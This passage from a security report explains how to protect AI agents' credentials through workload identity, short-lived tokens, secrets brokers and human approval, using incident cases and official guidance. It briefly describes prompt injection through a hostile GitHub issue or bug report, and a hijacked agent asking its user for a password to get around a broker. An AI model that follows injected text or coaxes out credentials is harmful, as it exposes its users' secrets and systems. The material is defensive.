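The fifth case is the Shai-Hulud worm. Trusted publishing would have left it fewer npm tokens to steal, and requiring human approval would have stopped it from publishing with any that remained.

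None of the five began with a breach of a central service, so it helps to add cases from earlier sections:

- **ARTEX.** Workload identity would have left no application secret on GitHub for the attackers' agents to find.
- **Salesloft Drift.** Accepting Drift's tokens only from its known addresses would probably have blocked the thief, while shorter access tokens would not.
- **PocketOS.** A token limited to changing web domains would have prevented the deletion.
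- **TanStack.** Human approval of each release could have stopped the malicious versions, which the trusted job published with a valid token.
- **Smithery.** Narrower permissions on the platform's own token would have kept its holder from running commands on customers' servers.
- **Northflank.** Customers who used workload identity where they could would have had fewer stored keys to replace after the breach.

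In several of these cases, the most useful change was narrower permissions or human approval, which a company can adopt without any of the three protections. None of the cases began with an orphaned account, so the table's row on orphaned accounts is based only on reasoning.

### How the protections depend on each other

The refund agent on AWS can use all three protections together. It can use its workload identity to get temporary credentials for cloud storage and to log in to a broker, which handles access to the services that accept neither an outside identity nor a short-lived token.

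To choose a method for each credential, an administrator can ask three questions in order:

1. Does the service accept a workload identity? If so, the agent can exchange its identity for a short-lived token. Cloud storage works this way.
2. If not, does the service support OAuth? If so, the agent can use short-lived access tokens, while the broker keeps the refresh token. This suits the issue tracker.
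3. If it supports neither, can a broker add the key to web requests or create a temporary login? The first suits the model's API key, and the second suits the database.

If the answer to all three is no, the secret has to stay static. The company can still keep it in a vault, narrow its permissions and give each program its own copy.

Errors in one layer also affect the others. If a loose attestation rule lets a malicious test script claim the refund agent's identity, the script can then log in to the broker and use every credential the agent is allowed to use.

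Outages spread in the same way. Suppose the identity server, the token issuer and the broker each fail 0.1% of the time, or about 9 hours a year, independently of one another. An agent that needs all three at every moment would lose access for

1 − 0.999³ ≈ 0.3%

of the time, or about 26 hours a year. Tokens that the agent already holds keep working during an outage until they expire, so the real figure would be lower. Very short lifetimes reduce this benefit.

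### One small team's order of adoption

Suppose Ana's team has six people, a coding agent on each laptop and the refund agent on its server. The team finds 40 static secrets that its agents can read. The counts and working times below are invented to show how each step affects the next.

| Step | Failure it reduces | Main cost | Static secrets still in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List every credential, name an owner and disable the unused ones | Orphaned accounts | Two days of asking colleagues, and a rare job that fails | 28 |
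| 2. Remove dangerous permissions | Excess permissions | Two days, and some refused requests to investigate | 28 |
| 3. Give each program its own key, and scan and revoke automatically | Keys in public code | Two days, false alarms and occasional outages | 28 |
| 4. Use workload identity for servers and build jobs | Stored keys on those machines | A week, and code to renew tokens | 18 |
| 5. Put the remaining secrets behind a broker | Secrets in context and on laptops | Two weeks, and a new service to protect and maintain | 3 |
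| 6. Require approval for large refunds and releases | Some harm from hijacked agents | Staff time for each request | 3 |

The steps are in this order because the early ones need little new software and reduce the work left for the later ones. If the team started with a broker, it would move 40 secrets there, including 12 that nobody needs. The database account would also still have permission to delete every order, and a hijacked agent could reliably use that permission through the broker.

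In step 3, the team separates the keys before turning on automatic revocation, to limit the outages. Three secrets remain after step 5 because the programs that use them need the real key, not a placeholder, to compute signatures.

The approvals in step 6 take more time as the agent does more work. At the median pace that Hossain and colleagues measured with their fuller prompt, reviewing 20 requests a day would take about 11 minutes. People would still approve some unsafe requests, so the team should keep its fixed limit on refund size even for approved requests.

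Some teams should use a different order. If a working key is already public, the team should revoke it before starting the inventory. If an agent reads messages from strangers and can spend money, the team should set up the approvals in step 6 before the agent starts work. A team building its first agent can begin with workload identity, because it has no old keys to replace.

### What official guidance recommends

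The broadest government advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK wrote together. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The guidance recommends that every agent have its own identity with its own keys or certificates, and that companies replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. It also recommends checking identity and permission again at each request, because an attacker could otherwise exploit a decision that the system made at startup and never reviewed.

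The guidance adds a remedy for orphaned accounts that none of the three protections provides. The company keeps a registry of approved agents, periodically compares it with the agents that are running, and refuses access to any agent or key that is not listed. Ben's "report-export" key would have stopped working once the festival was removed from the registry, but someone would still have had to remember to remove it.

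The agencies' advice differs most from the table in telling organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task could be reduced or dropped before giving it to an agent. The table covers only how to protect the credentials of an agent the company has already decided to use. Ana's refund agent handles payments and customers' orders, so it probably wouldn't count as low-risk however well the company protected it. The advice does address the hijacked agent, because an agent with access only to low-risk tasks can do little damage with the permissions it has.

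The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want agents to prove that they are running expected, unmodified code. That would expose a tampered program, but an agent misled by a hostile bug report would still pass because its code is unchanged. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies recommend approval by several agents. This offers less protection if all of them use the same model and read the same hostile text, since they could make the same mistake.

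NIST's August 2026 blog post, *Back to the Future*, is consistent with the table on static keys, excess permissions and separate identities. It recommends SPIFFE, OAuth and tokens tied to a private key. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), an earlier NIST draft for government agencies and cloud providers, also covers token theft.

NIST is more cautious about human approval than the joint guidance because of approval fatigue. The joint guidance calls for approval before actions such as system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. The two positions are compatible if a company reserves approval for a few serious actions. But outgoing connections are so common that approving each one would quickly tire people, so a fixed list of approved hosts is a better control for them.

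According to the post, a hijacked agent could also get around a broker by asking its user for a password, because MCP lets agents request more information during a task. MCP's guidance is not to request sensitive information this way, but a user who answers puts the secret straight into the model's context. Companies therefore need to tell staff never to type a credential into a conversation with an agent, even when the agent has a plausible reason for asking.

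NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) shows that companies cannot assume tokens from MCP servers are short-lived, because the protocol does not require tokens to expire or rotate. The agency recommends running tools in sandboxes, filtering outgoing traffic and putting expiry times on messages. Sandboxes, which are not among the three protections in the table, would help with theft from a developer's machine. If Ana's agent installed a malicious package inside a container without her personal files, the malware could steal only what the container held, but a package that Ana installed outside the container could still read everything.

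The NSA document cites the GitHub demonstration as an example of blanket access, and says this access let malicious or compromised tools read private repositories. But Invariant Labs stresses that its attack worked with fully trusted tools. Vetting the MCP server would not have stopped the attack, because it arrived in a GitHub issue.

None of the three main documents discusses secrets brokers. NSA's filtering proxy controls where data may go, but the agency does not suggest using it to hold credentials. The advice to replace static secrets therefore leaves a practical gap for services such as the company's old database. A broker would fill that gap by issuing temporary logins.
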